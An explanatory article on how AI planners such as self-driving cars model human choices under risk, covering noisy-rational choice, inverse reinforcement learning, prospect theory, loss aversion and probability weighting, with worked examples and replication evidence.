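# How AI Systems Model Human Biases in Decisions Under Risk

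## Why a machine needs a model of human choice

People facing a risky choice often do not pick the option with the best average result, and their deviations are predictable. This matters to engineers because many machines now act among people or try to learn what people want. Such a machine needs a human model, a rule for predicting what a person will do in a given situation. Most human models in use assume that people maximise reward but sometimes make random mistakes. Researchers in robotics, AI alignment, psychology and economics all ask whether, and when, a machine does better with a model that includes the predictable deviations.

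*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car waiting at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic. A human driver is approaching from the other side, and their light has just turned yellow. The car can turn safely if the driver stops, but turning leads to a collision if the driver speeds up to beat the light. Sensors can measure the other car's speed and position, but not what its driver is about to decide.

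Wrong predictions at left turns occasionally cause crashes. On June 3, 2022, a driverless taxi run by Cruise was turning left in San Francisco as a car came towards it at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator, the software predicted that the car would turn right into the taxi's path, and the taxi braked hard. The car instead left its lane, went straight on and hit the taxi's rear side. NBC New York reported minor injuries. The police put most of the blame on the speeding driver, and Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. Cruise still recalled the software on 80 vehicles and replaced it with a version that predicted better. The crash is evidence that prediction matters, but it isn't evidence about human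 biases, because the software misjudged the car's route rather than its driver's attitude to risk.

### From a prediction to an action

The planner is the part of an AI system that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. At the junction, it lists what the driver might do (accelerate or stop) and gets a probability for each from the human model. For each action the system could take, the planner then averages the possible results, weighted by those probabilities. It chooses the action with the best average.

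Suppose, with invented numbers, that turning in front of a driver is worth 5 points to the car if the driver stops and −100 if the driver accelerates, while waiting is worth 0. If the driver accelerates with probability P, turning is worth 5(1 − P) − 100P, which is above zero only when P is less than 5/105, or just under 5%. The car's decision therefore depends on its human model, since it should turn if the model estimates P at 2% and wait if the estimate is 10%. Raising the estimate from 60% to 90% would not change the decision, because both are above the threshold.

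### Expected value and expected utility

To predict the driver, most human models ask what the driver stands to gain or lose. In a survey version of the case, Kwon and colleagues had drivers imagine returning a rental car. Running the red light costs a $500 ticket, and stopping makes the car late, which costs a fee. The expected value of an action a is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its true probability:

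EV(a) = Σₖ pₖ · xₖ

Here xₖ is the payoff of outcome k and pₖ is its probability. Suppose the late fee is $100. If the light turns red 5% of the time, accelerating costs $25 on average and stopping costs $100, so accelerating is better. If it turns red 95% of the time, accelerating costs $475 on average, so stopping is better.

Expected utility is the same average taken over how much each outcome is worth to the person:

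EU(a) = Σₖ pₖ · u(xₖ)

The function u need not rise in proportion to money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in the eighteenth century that an extra dollar means less to the rich than to the poor. A certain $50 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing have the same expected value. But for a person whose utility is the square root of the money, the certain $50 has a utility of about 7.1, while the flip has an expected utility of only 5, the same as a certain $25. That person is risk-averse and prefers the certain $50 without making any error in arithmetic or logic.

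Both formulas need probabilities. Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known, as with a fair coin, and of uncertainty when they are not. A driver faces risk if someone has told them the probability is 5%, and uncertainty if they can only judge from past yellow lights.

### Decisions in sequence

Driving across a town takes many choices, and each one affects the next. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the standard mathematics. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition function:

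T(s, a, s′) = the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by ρᵗ. The discount factor ρ lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the chance that the process continues for another step.

The Bellman equation gives the value of being in a state when the agent acts as well as possible from there on:

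V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + ρ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. A state's value is the best available combination of immediate reward and discounted future value. A computer can start with every value at zero and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. The best action in each state is then the one that achieves the maximum.

In a partially observable Markov decision process the agent cannot see the state. It receives an observation o, which has probability O(s′, a, o) when action a has led to state s′, and it keeps a belief b, meaning a probability for every state. After each step it revises the belief:

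b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

This sum runs over the states s the agent might have been in, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the rest look alike. The robot starts with equal belief in the three ordinary squares. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west, and then does not see the goal. Its belief is now 10% for the first square and 45% each for the second and fourth. The framework does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to learn about it, and one action can do both, as when a waiting car edges forward to see whether the other driver slows down.

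Kwon and colleagues model the junction as a human and a robot acting at the same moment. Their planner first solves a Bellman equation from the human's side, using a guess about the robot's behaviour (in the simplest version, that every robot action is equally likely). This gives a value for each state the human could reach. The human model turns those values into probabilities for the human's actions, which the robot uses to maximise its own reward.

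### The optimal and noisy-rational models

Write R(a) for the expected reward to the person of action a. In the optimal model, the person always takes the action with the highest R(a). In the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, better actions are only more likely:

P(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / Σ exp(β · R(b))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action b available to the person. The rationality coefficient β, which is zero or more, sets how reliably the person picks the better action. For the rental-car driver at a light that turns red 5% of the time, accelerating is better by $75 on average. The predicted chance of accelerating is 50% when β is 0, 82% when β is 0.02 per dollar, and 98% when β is 0.05 per dollar. As β grows without limit, the formula approaches the optimal model.

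Only the gap in reward matters, since P(a)/P(b) = exp(β · (R(a) − R(b))). It follows that no value of β makes the worse of two actions the likelier one, a limit that a Stanford AI Lab post on the yellow-light research puts at the centre of its case against the model. It also follows that β means nothing until someone fixes the units of reward. As Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out, choices reveal only the product of β and the reward scale. If the same driver's losses are counted in cents, β has to shrink a hundredfold. A β fitted in one experiment therefore cannot simply move to another. (Some papers call β a temperature, which is confusing, because it is the inverse of one.)

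Pitis describes the formula as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Its two-option form underlies the training of language models on human preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people value from their demonstrations. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms for this task assume that the demonstrator is optimal, is noisy-rational, or follows a variant of noisy rationality that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.

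### Where the formula came from

The oldest root is in psychology, where R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the ratio between the probabilities of two options should not depend on which other options are available. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) gives the resulting rule, in which the chance of choosing an option is its share of the total desirability of all the options. To get an exponential, we must also assume that the ratio depends only on the difference in reward. If the first of three options beats the second by d₁ and the second beats the third by d₂, multiplying those two ratios must give the ratio of the first option to the third. The function ψ that converts reward differences into ratios must therefore satisfy ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials, exp(βd). Pitis notes that this argument needs at least three options.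 The driver at the yellow light has only two, and many other increasing functions would satisfy Luce's condition equally well for a choice like that.

Economists arrived at the formula while forecasting travel. Daniel McFadden, who drew on Luce, recalled in ACCESS Magazine how he tried to predict the use of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's electric railway, before it opened. In his theory, travellers pursue their own interest, but their tastes differ, so an analyst can state only the probability of each choice. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that the resulting multinomial logit model is equivalent to Luce's rule after a suitable transformation. McFadden's team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admits that some of this was luck, because the team had overestimated both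 bus use and people's willingness to walk to a station. Nobody in this theory makes a mistake, and the randomness represents what the analyst does not know about people's tastes. Robotics researchers adopted the same formula but usually interpret the randomness as human error. Data with one choice per person is not enough to distinguish the two interpretations.

A third line runs through Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about from the routes they take. The trouble is that too many answers fit. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes any route optimal. Ziebart and colleagues required the model to match the drivers' average route features, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left turns. Among all the distributions over routes that do this, they picked the one with the greatest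 entropy, which adds no preference that the data do not call for. It has the familiar form:

P(route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / Z(θ)

Here f(route) lists the features, θ holds the reward weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The team fitted the model to GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh drivers. On 7,403 trips not used in the fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing method. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) later used the entropy argument in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* to derive the formula for a person who accepts an average reward within a margin ε of the best. A larger margin gives a smaller β.

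Several fields reached the same formula, but this is better evidence that it is convenient than that it describes people accurately. Luce's condition fails even in simple cases. Bobu and colleagues asked people to pick a route around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left when there was one good route on each side. When two more routes were added on the right, similar to the one already there, the noisy-rational model treated each as a separate option and predicted that only 23% would go left, but 41% did. The group was small (37 people), but the gap was statistically significant. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the formula's advantages but concludes that inferring human values accurately requires richer models.

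### Suboptimal choices, random errors and biases

In this literature, a choice is suboptimal if another available action has a higher expected reward under the reward function the modeller wrote. Changing the modeller's numbers can therefore change which choice counts as suboptimal. Kwon and colleagues call braking the rational choice for a driver who has a 95% chance of making the light when failure might mean a collision. In their survey, the odds are the same but the penalty is a $500 ticket, and accelerating is optimal.

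The standard for judging a choice is also open to dispute. Offered $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130, people tend to take the $100, which is suboptimal in dollars because the gamble has an expected value of $104. But the choice is correct for someone whose utility is the square root of the dollar amount, since the $100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 9.1. Philosophers disagree even about whether expected utility is the right standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

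Whatever standard it judges choices by, a planner has to know whether people depart from it at random or in one direction. A driver who judges distances sometimes too long and sometimes too short makes random errors, which tend to cancel out over many encounters. A bias, which Kwon and colleagues define as a systematic error in judgment, pushes the same way each time, so it does not cancel out. If seventy people in a hundred take the certain $100, a noisy-rational model with rewards in dollars can do no better than lower β until it predicts an even split. Kwon and colleagues therefore keep the exponential formula, but their risk-aware model replaces expected rewards with values from cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice under risk that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992.

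## How people value gains and losses

Bernoulli's point that an extra dollar means less to the rich is also the oldest explanation of caution about risk. It makes the graph of a person's utility concave, which means that the curve climbs ever more slowly. On a concave curve the average of two utilities lies below the utility of the average, so the person prefers a sure amount to any gamble with the same expected value. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, set out the two standard measures of this preference. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person likes exactly as much as the gamble, and the risk premium is what they would give up to be rid of the risk:

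CE = u⁻¹(EU)

Risk premium = EV − CE

Suppose someone has $10,000, and their utility is the square root of their total wealth. They can bet on a coin flip that loses them $100 or wins them $110. Declining leaves their utility at 100. Betting takes it to 99.499 or 100.548, and the average of the two, 100.024, is the utility of having $10,004.72. The bet is worth $4.72 to this person, only 28 cents less than its expected value of $5, so they take it. If the bet were fifty times larger, with $5,000 to lose and $5,500 to win, its expected value would be $250. But the average utility would fall to 97.6, the same as having about $9,527 for certain, so the person would refuse.

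The premium grew from 28 cents to more than $700 because it depends on the square of the stakes. For modest bets it is approximately

Risk premium ≈ ½ · (−u″/u′) · σ²

where σ² is the variance of the gamble and −u″/u′ measures how sharply the utility function bends. Someone whose caution comes only from gently curved utility should therefore be nearly indifferent to risk when little is at stake.

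### Rabin's calibration theorem

Many people do refuse bets like the one for $100 and $110. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that explaining these refusals with a more sharply curved utility function has absurd consequences. If a person with concave utility refuses that bet at every level of wealth, they must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large.

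Someone who refuses the bet at wealth w values the next $110 no more than the last $100, so the next 110 dollars are worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as the last 100. Because utility is concave, the dollar at w + 110 is also worth at most 10/11 as much as the dollar at w − 100, which is $210 lower. The person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar must shrink to at most 10/11 of its previous level with each further $210. A dollar gained after $2,100 of winnings is therefore worth at most 39% as much as a dollar at current wealth, and one gained after $21,000 is worth less than 0.01% as much.

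Measure everything in dollars at their present value to the person. An unlimited prize is then worth at most

210 · (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

For losses, the same factor works in reverse, so each lost dollar hurts more than the one before. Losing $1,680 lowers the person's utility by at least 2,400 units. They would therefore refuse to risk $1,680 on a coin flip, whatever the prize, and Rabin's tighter bounds lower this figure to $1,000. Nobody behaves like this, so sharply curved utility can't explain why people turn down small bets.

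Giving up expected utility is not enough to solve the problem. Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to general alternatives. A more promising solution is to let utility depend on changes in wealth rather than on total wealth. Some economists consider this a version of expected utility, though it needs a reference level from which to measure the changes. Rabin suspected that loss aversion, which also needs a reference level, was the main cause of people's caution over small stakes.

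### The value function

Kahneman and Tversky built their prospect theory of 1979 on changes of this kind. Its value function v replaces the utility of wealth, and it has three properties. People count outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now. They show diminishing sensitivity, which means that a change matters less the further it lies from that point. And they are loss-averse, so a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the function this form, where x is the distance from the reference point:

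v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^α for losses (x < 0)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters separately for each of 25 graduate students. The median was 0.88 for the exponent α and 2.25 for the loss-aversion coefficient λ. With α = 0.88, going from a gain of $10 to one of $20 adds 6.4 units of value, while going from $110 to $120 adds only 5.0. An exponent this close to 1 bends the curve only slightly. λ has a larger effect because it makes the curve steeper for losses than for gains, which puts a kink at the reference point.

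Take a 50/50 bet to win $150 or lose $100, and leave probability weighting (the distortion of stated probabilities) aside for now:

v(150) = 150^0.88 ≈ 82.2

v(−100) = −2.25 · 100^0.88 ≈ −129.5

½ · 82.2 − ½ · 129.5 ≈ −23.6

The bet has an expected value of +$25, but this person values it below zero, the value of declining, so they decline. They would need a possible gain of about $251 to accept. Because both sides of the function are powers with the same exponent, the required ratio of gain to loss is about 2.5 for any stake. The kink produces caution about small bets without the absurd caution about large ones. This person turns down the bet in Rabin's example, a loss of $100 or a gain of $110, but would risk $1,000 for a possible gain above roughly $2,513.

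The students' own answers were somewhat less extreme than the formula implies. Tversky and Kahneman asked how large a gain would make a 50-50 bet acceptable, and the median answer was roughly twice the possible loss in each case: $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150.

Two further questions give the clearest evidence that a reference point matters. In the first, the students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger amount. They wanted the larger amount to be $62 more than the original $50 to make up for the extra $30 they could lose. The second question added $70 to each of the known amounts, so that nobody could lose anything. The worse outcome again fell by $30, from a gain of $50 to a gain of $20, but the students now wanted only $29 more in the better outcome to make up for it. Seventy dollars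 is trivial compared with anyone's lifetime wealth, so a smooth utility function of wealth would barely change over that distance.

The value function also implies that people take risks to avoid losses. A person with these parameters prefers an even chance of losing $100 to a certain loss of $50, because losing the second $50 hurts less than losing the first. The students considered this gamble as bad as a certain loss of $42, and they valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36. When the chance of winning or losing was at least 50%, all 25 students mostly avoided risk for gains and mostly sought it for losses. The value function's curvature explains only part of this pattern. With α = 0.88 alone, the gambles would be equivalent to a certain gain or loss of about $45, and probability weighting explains much of the remaining difference.

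### How framing moves the reference point

If people judge outcomes against a reference point, a description that moves that point can change their choice even when the outcomes stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) tested this in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* with what became known as the Asian disease problem. They asked 152 students to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the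 certain option, although it was the same programme.

The value function reproduces the reversal. In terms of lives saved, the certain option is worth 200^0.88 ≈ 106, and the gamble is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93. In terms of deaths, the certain option is worth −λ · 195 and the gamble −λ · 186, so the gamble is better for any positive λ. Within the theory, diminishing sensitivity produces the reversal, although people often cite the problem as a case of loss aversion.

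Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, points out that in expected utility theory, wording should not affect a person's attitude to risk. When it does, it can cost them money. In another of the 1981 problems, 150 students faced two decisions at once. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The combination that 73% of them picked amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose. When the researchers showed these totals to 86 other people, all of them chose the better combination.

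The size of the framing effect is less certain than its existence. In 2014, 36 research teams repeated the disease problem and found a clearly smaller effect. Gaines put a COVID-19 version to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020, when the choice was no longer far-fetched, and found a gap of about 5 points, which was not statistically significant, compared with 50 points in 1981. The wording may have contributed to the small gap, because it made it easier to see that the two options had the same expected result. Taking the decision seriously may not weaken framing, since respondents who knew somebody killed by the disease showed a larger gap of about 20 points, though with only 134 people this too could be chance. Most of the eleven other estimates from 2020 were at least as large as the 2014 figure, although none reached the original.

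Another objection is that readers of the original problem might be reacting to missing information, since "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers all 600. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 people, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions of every option. Mismatched descriptions accounted for part of the framing effect, but it still appeared among the people who saw complete descriptions. The effect also does not depend on middling odds like one in three. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* reports a preregistered experiment with 807 people in which the effect was smaller at extreme probabilities but still sizeable.

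### How well the evidence holds up

The original studies used small groups, mostly students, and hypothetical money. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, therefore put 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currency and the amounts. In the pooled data, 94% of the original results replicated, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that had been used as evidence against expected utility. The effects were usually smaller than in 1979. The weakest finding was the switch from caution over gains to risk-taking over losses, and one of the comparisons that tested it replicated in only 16% of the countries.

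Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in these comparisons, against about 44% for expected utility. The test favored prospect theory, because any pattern that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. The study also did not measure λ, which is a more important limit for anyone who wants to use the value function. Measuring λ requires bets in which a person can either win or lose, because λ cancels out of any choice between losses alone.

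*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) is the best source for the size of λ. It combines 607 estimates from 150 articles and reports a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The famous estimate of 2.25 is therefore somewhat high. Estimates vary widely between studies, and few features of study design explain much of the variation. The earlier working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reports a median of 1.69 for the raw estimates, about 6% of which were at or below 1, where there is no loss aversion. A minority of people with very high values also raises the average within a study. When researchers estimated λ person by person, the reported means averaged 2.95, while the reported medians averaged 1.83.

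Journals may prefer papers that find loss aversion. Brown and colleagues found that estimates from unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower, though that difference could be due to chance. They also describe a rival analysis by Walasek and colleagues, who fitted one model to the raw data behind 19 estimates and got a mean of only 1.31. Using 1.31 instead of 1.955 changes which bets people are predicted to take. At α = 0.88, a person with λ = 1.31 needs a possible gain of $136 to risk $100 on a coin flip, while one with λ = 1.955 needs $214, so only the first would take the $150 bet worked out above.

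Even a single study's λ can be misleading if its formula has different exponents for gains and losses. How heavily a loss weighs relative to an equal gain then depends on the amount, and λ changes when the same amounts are expressed in cents instead of dollars. Brown and colleagues point out that equal exponents avoid the problem.

Some psychologists doubt that loss aversion is a general trait of choice. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the Descriptive Value of Loss Aversion in Decisions under Risk*, argue that it appears mainly under certain conditions, including high stakes and a safe option presented as the status quo. If they are right about small stakes, the caution that Rabin set out to explain is also less common than economists assumed. However, the students in the 1992 study wanted proportionally more compensation for a $25 loss than for a $150 one, though none of them stood to lose real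 money. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues replied to the doubts in *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020) with five samples totalling 17,720 people. Loss aversion was weaker among people with more knowledge, experience and education, but they concluded that it varies rather than disappears. It seems safe to expect most people to be loss-averse over sums that matter to them, but not to assume a particular λ for a particular person and a trivial sum.

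### The reference point is not observed

A machine that uses the value function has to subtract a reference point from every outcome, but the function does not specify what that point is. Tversky and Kahneman treated framing as a separate stage before valuation, and wrote that "no formal theory of framing is available". The reference point may be what the person has now, what they expected to have or what would satisfy them, and Vaidanis and Kountouris note that it can vary between people and between situations. Researchers usually assume one. In about three quarters of the estimates that Brown and colleagues collected, the reference point was zero. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where the experimenter writes the bets and labels the losses, but nobody labels the outcomes for a driver at a junction.

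Consider again the driver returning a rental car, who pays a $100 late fee for stopping and risks a $500 ticket by accelerating. Suppose the light turns red in time to catch them 15% of the time. If the driver counts from paying nothing, stopping is a certain loss, with a value of −129, and accelerating has a value of −0.15 · 2.25 · 500^0.88 ≈ −80. This driver accelerates. Now suppose the driver has been stuck in traffic for an hour and has already written off the late fee. Stopping then costs nothing compared with what they expect, so its value is zero. Accelerating offers an 85% chance to gain $100 and a 15% chance to lose a further $400:

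0.85 · 100^0.88 − 0.15 · 2.25 · 400^0.88 ≈ 48.9 − 65.8 = −16.9

This driver stops. Both drivers face the same fee, ticket and odds, and have the same α and λ. No sensor on another car can detect which of them is driving.

Observing the driver's choices may not reveal the reference point either. If a machine assumes a reference point of zero and the second driver stops, it can't explain the choice by raising λ, because λ multiplies both options equally. It could fit the choice only by raising α above 1.18, which would wrongly imply that each further dollar of loss hurts this driver more than the one before.

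## How people distort stated probabilities

The value function describes how people value outcomes, but people also have to weigh those outcomes by their probabilities. Expected utility theory assumes that they use the probabilities as stated. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices, now called the Allais paradox, in which most people choose in a way that no utility function can explain.

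The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Most people take the certain million in the first and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. If u is utility and the amounts are in millions, the first preference means

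u(1) > 0.10 · u(5) + 0.89 · u(1) + 0.01 · u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 · u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 · u(1) > 0.10 · u(5) + 0.01 · u(0)

The second preference means

0.10 · u(5) + 0.90 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(1) + 0.89 · u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 · u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 · u(5) + 0.01 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(1)

This is the reverse of the first result, so no utility function u fits both preferences. In each choice, both options include an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The two choices differ only in that shared outcome, which should cancel out under expected utility.

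Raising a chance from 99% to 100% matters more to people than raising it from 10% to 11%, a tendency Kahneman and Tversky called the certainty effect. In a pair of questions from the 1980s, 78% of people preferred $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45. The researchers then divided both chances by four, which cannot change which option has the higher expected utility. But given a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, 58% preferred the chance of $45.

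Professional experience with money does not remove the effect. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers hypothetical bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points and either $75,000 or nothing otherwise. In the second, neither option paid anything if the index rose by less than 30 points, and 77% preferred the bet on $75,000. Just over half (53%) made both choices.

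Regret is another possible explanation, since someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing will know what they gave up. Regret theory can account for Allais's version if people treat the two options as independent gambles, but it cannot explain the money managers' choices. Both of their options depended on the same movement of the index, and regret theory predicts no reversal in that case. But Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) found that Allais-type choices depend partly on how people weigh probabilities and partly on the alternative on offer. They attributed the choices of 38% of their participants mainly to probability weighting.

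### The weighting function

Prospect theory replaces each probability with a decision weight. A weight is not a belief, since a person can know that a chance is 5% and still let it count for more. Tversky and Kahneman used this formula for gains:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses, δ takes the place of γ. At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability, and smaller values bend the curve more. The median estimates in the 1992 experiment were γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed an alternative, which he derived from a condition on people's choices:

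w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^η)

Here η is between 0 and 1, and the curve crosses the line w(p) = p at about 37% for every value of η. The weights below use η = 0.65 for Prelec's curve.

| Stated probability | Weight for gains (γ = 0.61) | Weight for losses (δ = 0.69) | Prelec (η = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| 20% | 26.1% | 25.7% | 25.6% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% | 45.5% |
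| 80% | 60.7% | 66.9% | 68.6% |
| 95% | 79.3% | 85.0% | 86.5% |

All three curves are steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. For gains, raising the probability from 95% to 100% adds about 21 points of weight, more than raising it from 50% to 80%.

This is enough to explain the switch between $30 and $45. With the exponent α = 0.88, winning $45 is worth 1.43 times as much as winning $30. An 80% chance has only 0.61 times the weight of certainty, and 0.61 · 1.43 is about 0.87, so an 80% chance of $45 is worth less than a certain $30. But a 20% chance has 0.90 times the weight of a 25% chance, and 0.90 · 1.43 is about 1.28, so a 20% chance of $45 is worth more than a 25% chance of $30.

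Tversky and Kahneman considered their formula a good approximation between 5% and 95%. It is much less reliable outside that range, because people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether. If a planner extends the curve to a one-in-a-million collision, its estimate of how people weigh that risk is therefore a guess. Fitting the 1992 formula to data can also produce a value of γ below about 0.28, where the curve falls over part of its range. A higher chance of winning could then make a gamble less attractive under the formula.

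### Why the outcomes have to be ranked

The 1979 version of prospect theory applied the weighting function to each outcome's probability separately, which can make a plainly worse option look better. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, explain the problem by splitting one outcome into two. Suppose that one ticket has a 10% chance of $100, and another has a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. Nobody should prefer the second ticket, since it never pays more and sometimes pays less. With the 1992 parameters and separate weights, though, its value is higher:

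First ticket: w(0.10) · v(100) = 0.186 · 57.5 ≈ 10.7

Second ticket: w(0.05) · v(100) + w(0.05) · v(99) = 0.132 · 57.5 + 0.132 · 57.0 ≈ 15.1

Two 5% chances have a combined weight of 26%, while a single 10% chance has a weight of 19%. Preferring the second ticket violates stochastic dominance, the rule that an option is better if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some.

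The error grows with the number of outcomes. *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a lottery with 99 slightly different prizes, each a fraction of a cent above $1 and each with a 1% chance. Separate weighting makes this lottery worth $6.90, more than six times its largest prize. Kahneman and Tversky dealt with such cases in 1979 by assuming that people notice and discard dominated options before evaluating the rest. Bernheim and Sprenger note that most economists found this assumption unsatisfactory.

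The economist John Quiggin published a better solution in 1982, which Tversky and Kahneman adopted for cumulative prospect theory. Instead of weighting the chance of each outcome, it weights the chance of doing at least that well. Gains are ranked from the best downwards, and the decision weight of a gain x is

π⁺(x) = w⁺(chance of x or better) − w⁺(chance of better than x)

Losses are ranked from the worst upwards:

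π⁻(x) = w⁻(chance of x or worse) − w⁻(chance of worse than x)

The value of the whole option is then

V = Σ π⁺(x) · v(x) over the gains + Σ π⁻(x) · v(x) over the losses

In the second ticket, $100 still has the weight w(0.05), or 13.2%, but $99 now has only w(0.10) − w(0.05), or 5.5%. Together they have the same weight as the 10% chance in the first ticket, so the second ticket is worth slightly less, as it should be.

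The gamble in Allais's first choice has three outcomes, so it shows the ranking step clearly:

- $5 million is the best outcome, with a weight of w(0.10) = 18.6%.
- $1 million or better has a chance of 99%, so the weight of $1 million is w(0.99) − w(0.10) = 91.2% − 18.6% = 72.5% (before rounding).
- Nothing is the worst outcome, with the remaining weight of 1 − w(0.99) = 8.8%.

The 1% chance of ending up with nothing therefore counts almost nine times as much as it should, which makes the certain million more attractive. In the second choice, an 11% chance gets a weight of 19.5% and a 10% chance gets 18.6%, so the extra percentage point hardly matters.

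These weights allow the usual pair of answers if $5 million is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million to the person. Under expected utility, no ratio allows both answers. But with α = 0.88, the ratio is about 4.1, so a person with the median parameters from 1992 should take the gamble in Allais's first choice. To produce the usual answers, the value function would have to be much flatter for millions of dollars than it was for the experiment's amounts, none of which exceeded $400. The median parameters reproduce the usual answers to the version that Kahneman and Tversky used in 1979, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500.

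Gains and losses have separate weights, which need not add up to 1 when an option contains both. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a die roll in which a player wins the number of dollars shown if it is even and pays that number if it is odd. Each face has a probability of 16.7%, but the weights at the median parameters are quite different:

| Result | −$5 | −$3 | −$1 | +$2 | +$4 | +$6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
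| Decision weight | 23.1% | 11.9% | 10.5% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 23.9% |

This person gives the extreme results more weight and the middle ones less. The gains add up to a value of 1.64 and the losses to −3.08, for a total of −1.44, so the person would refuse the game even though it pays 50 cents on average.

### A complete calculation

Consider again the choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130, where the gamble has the higher expected value ($104). In CPT, with a reference point of zero:

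V($100) = 100^0.88 ≈ 57.5

V(gamble) = w(0.80) · 130^0.88 ≈ 0.607 · 72.5 ≈ 44.0

The gamble is worth the same to the person as a certain $74, so CPT predicts that they take the $100.

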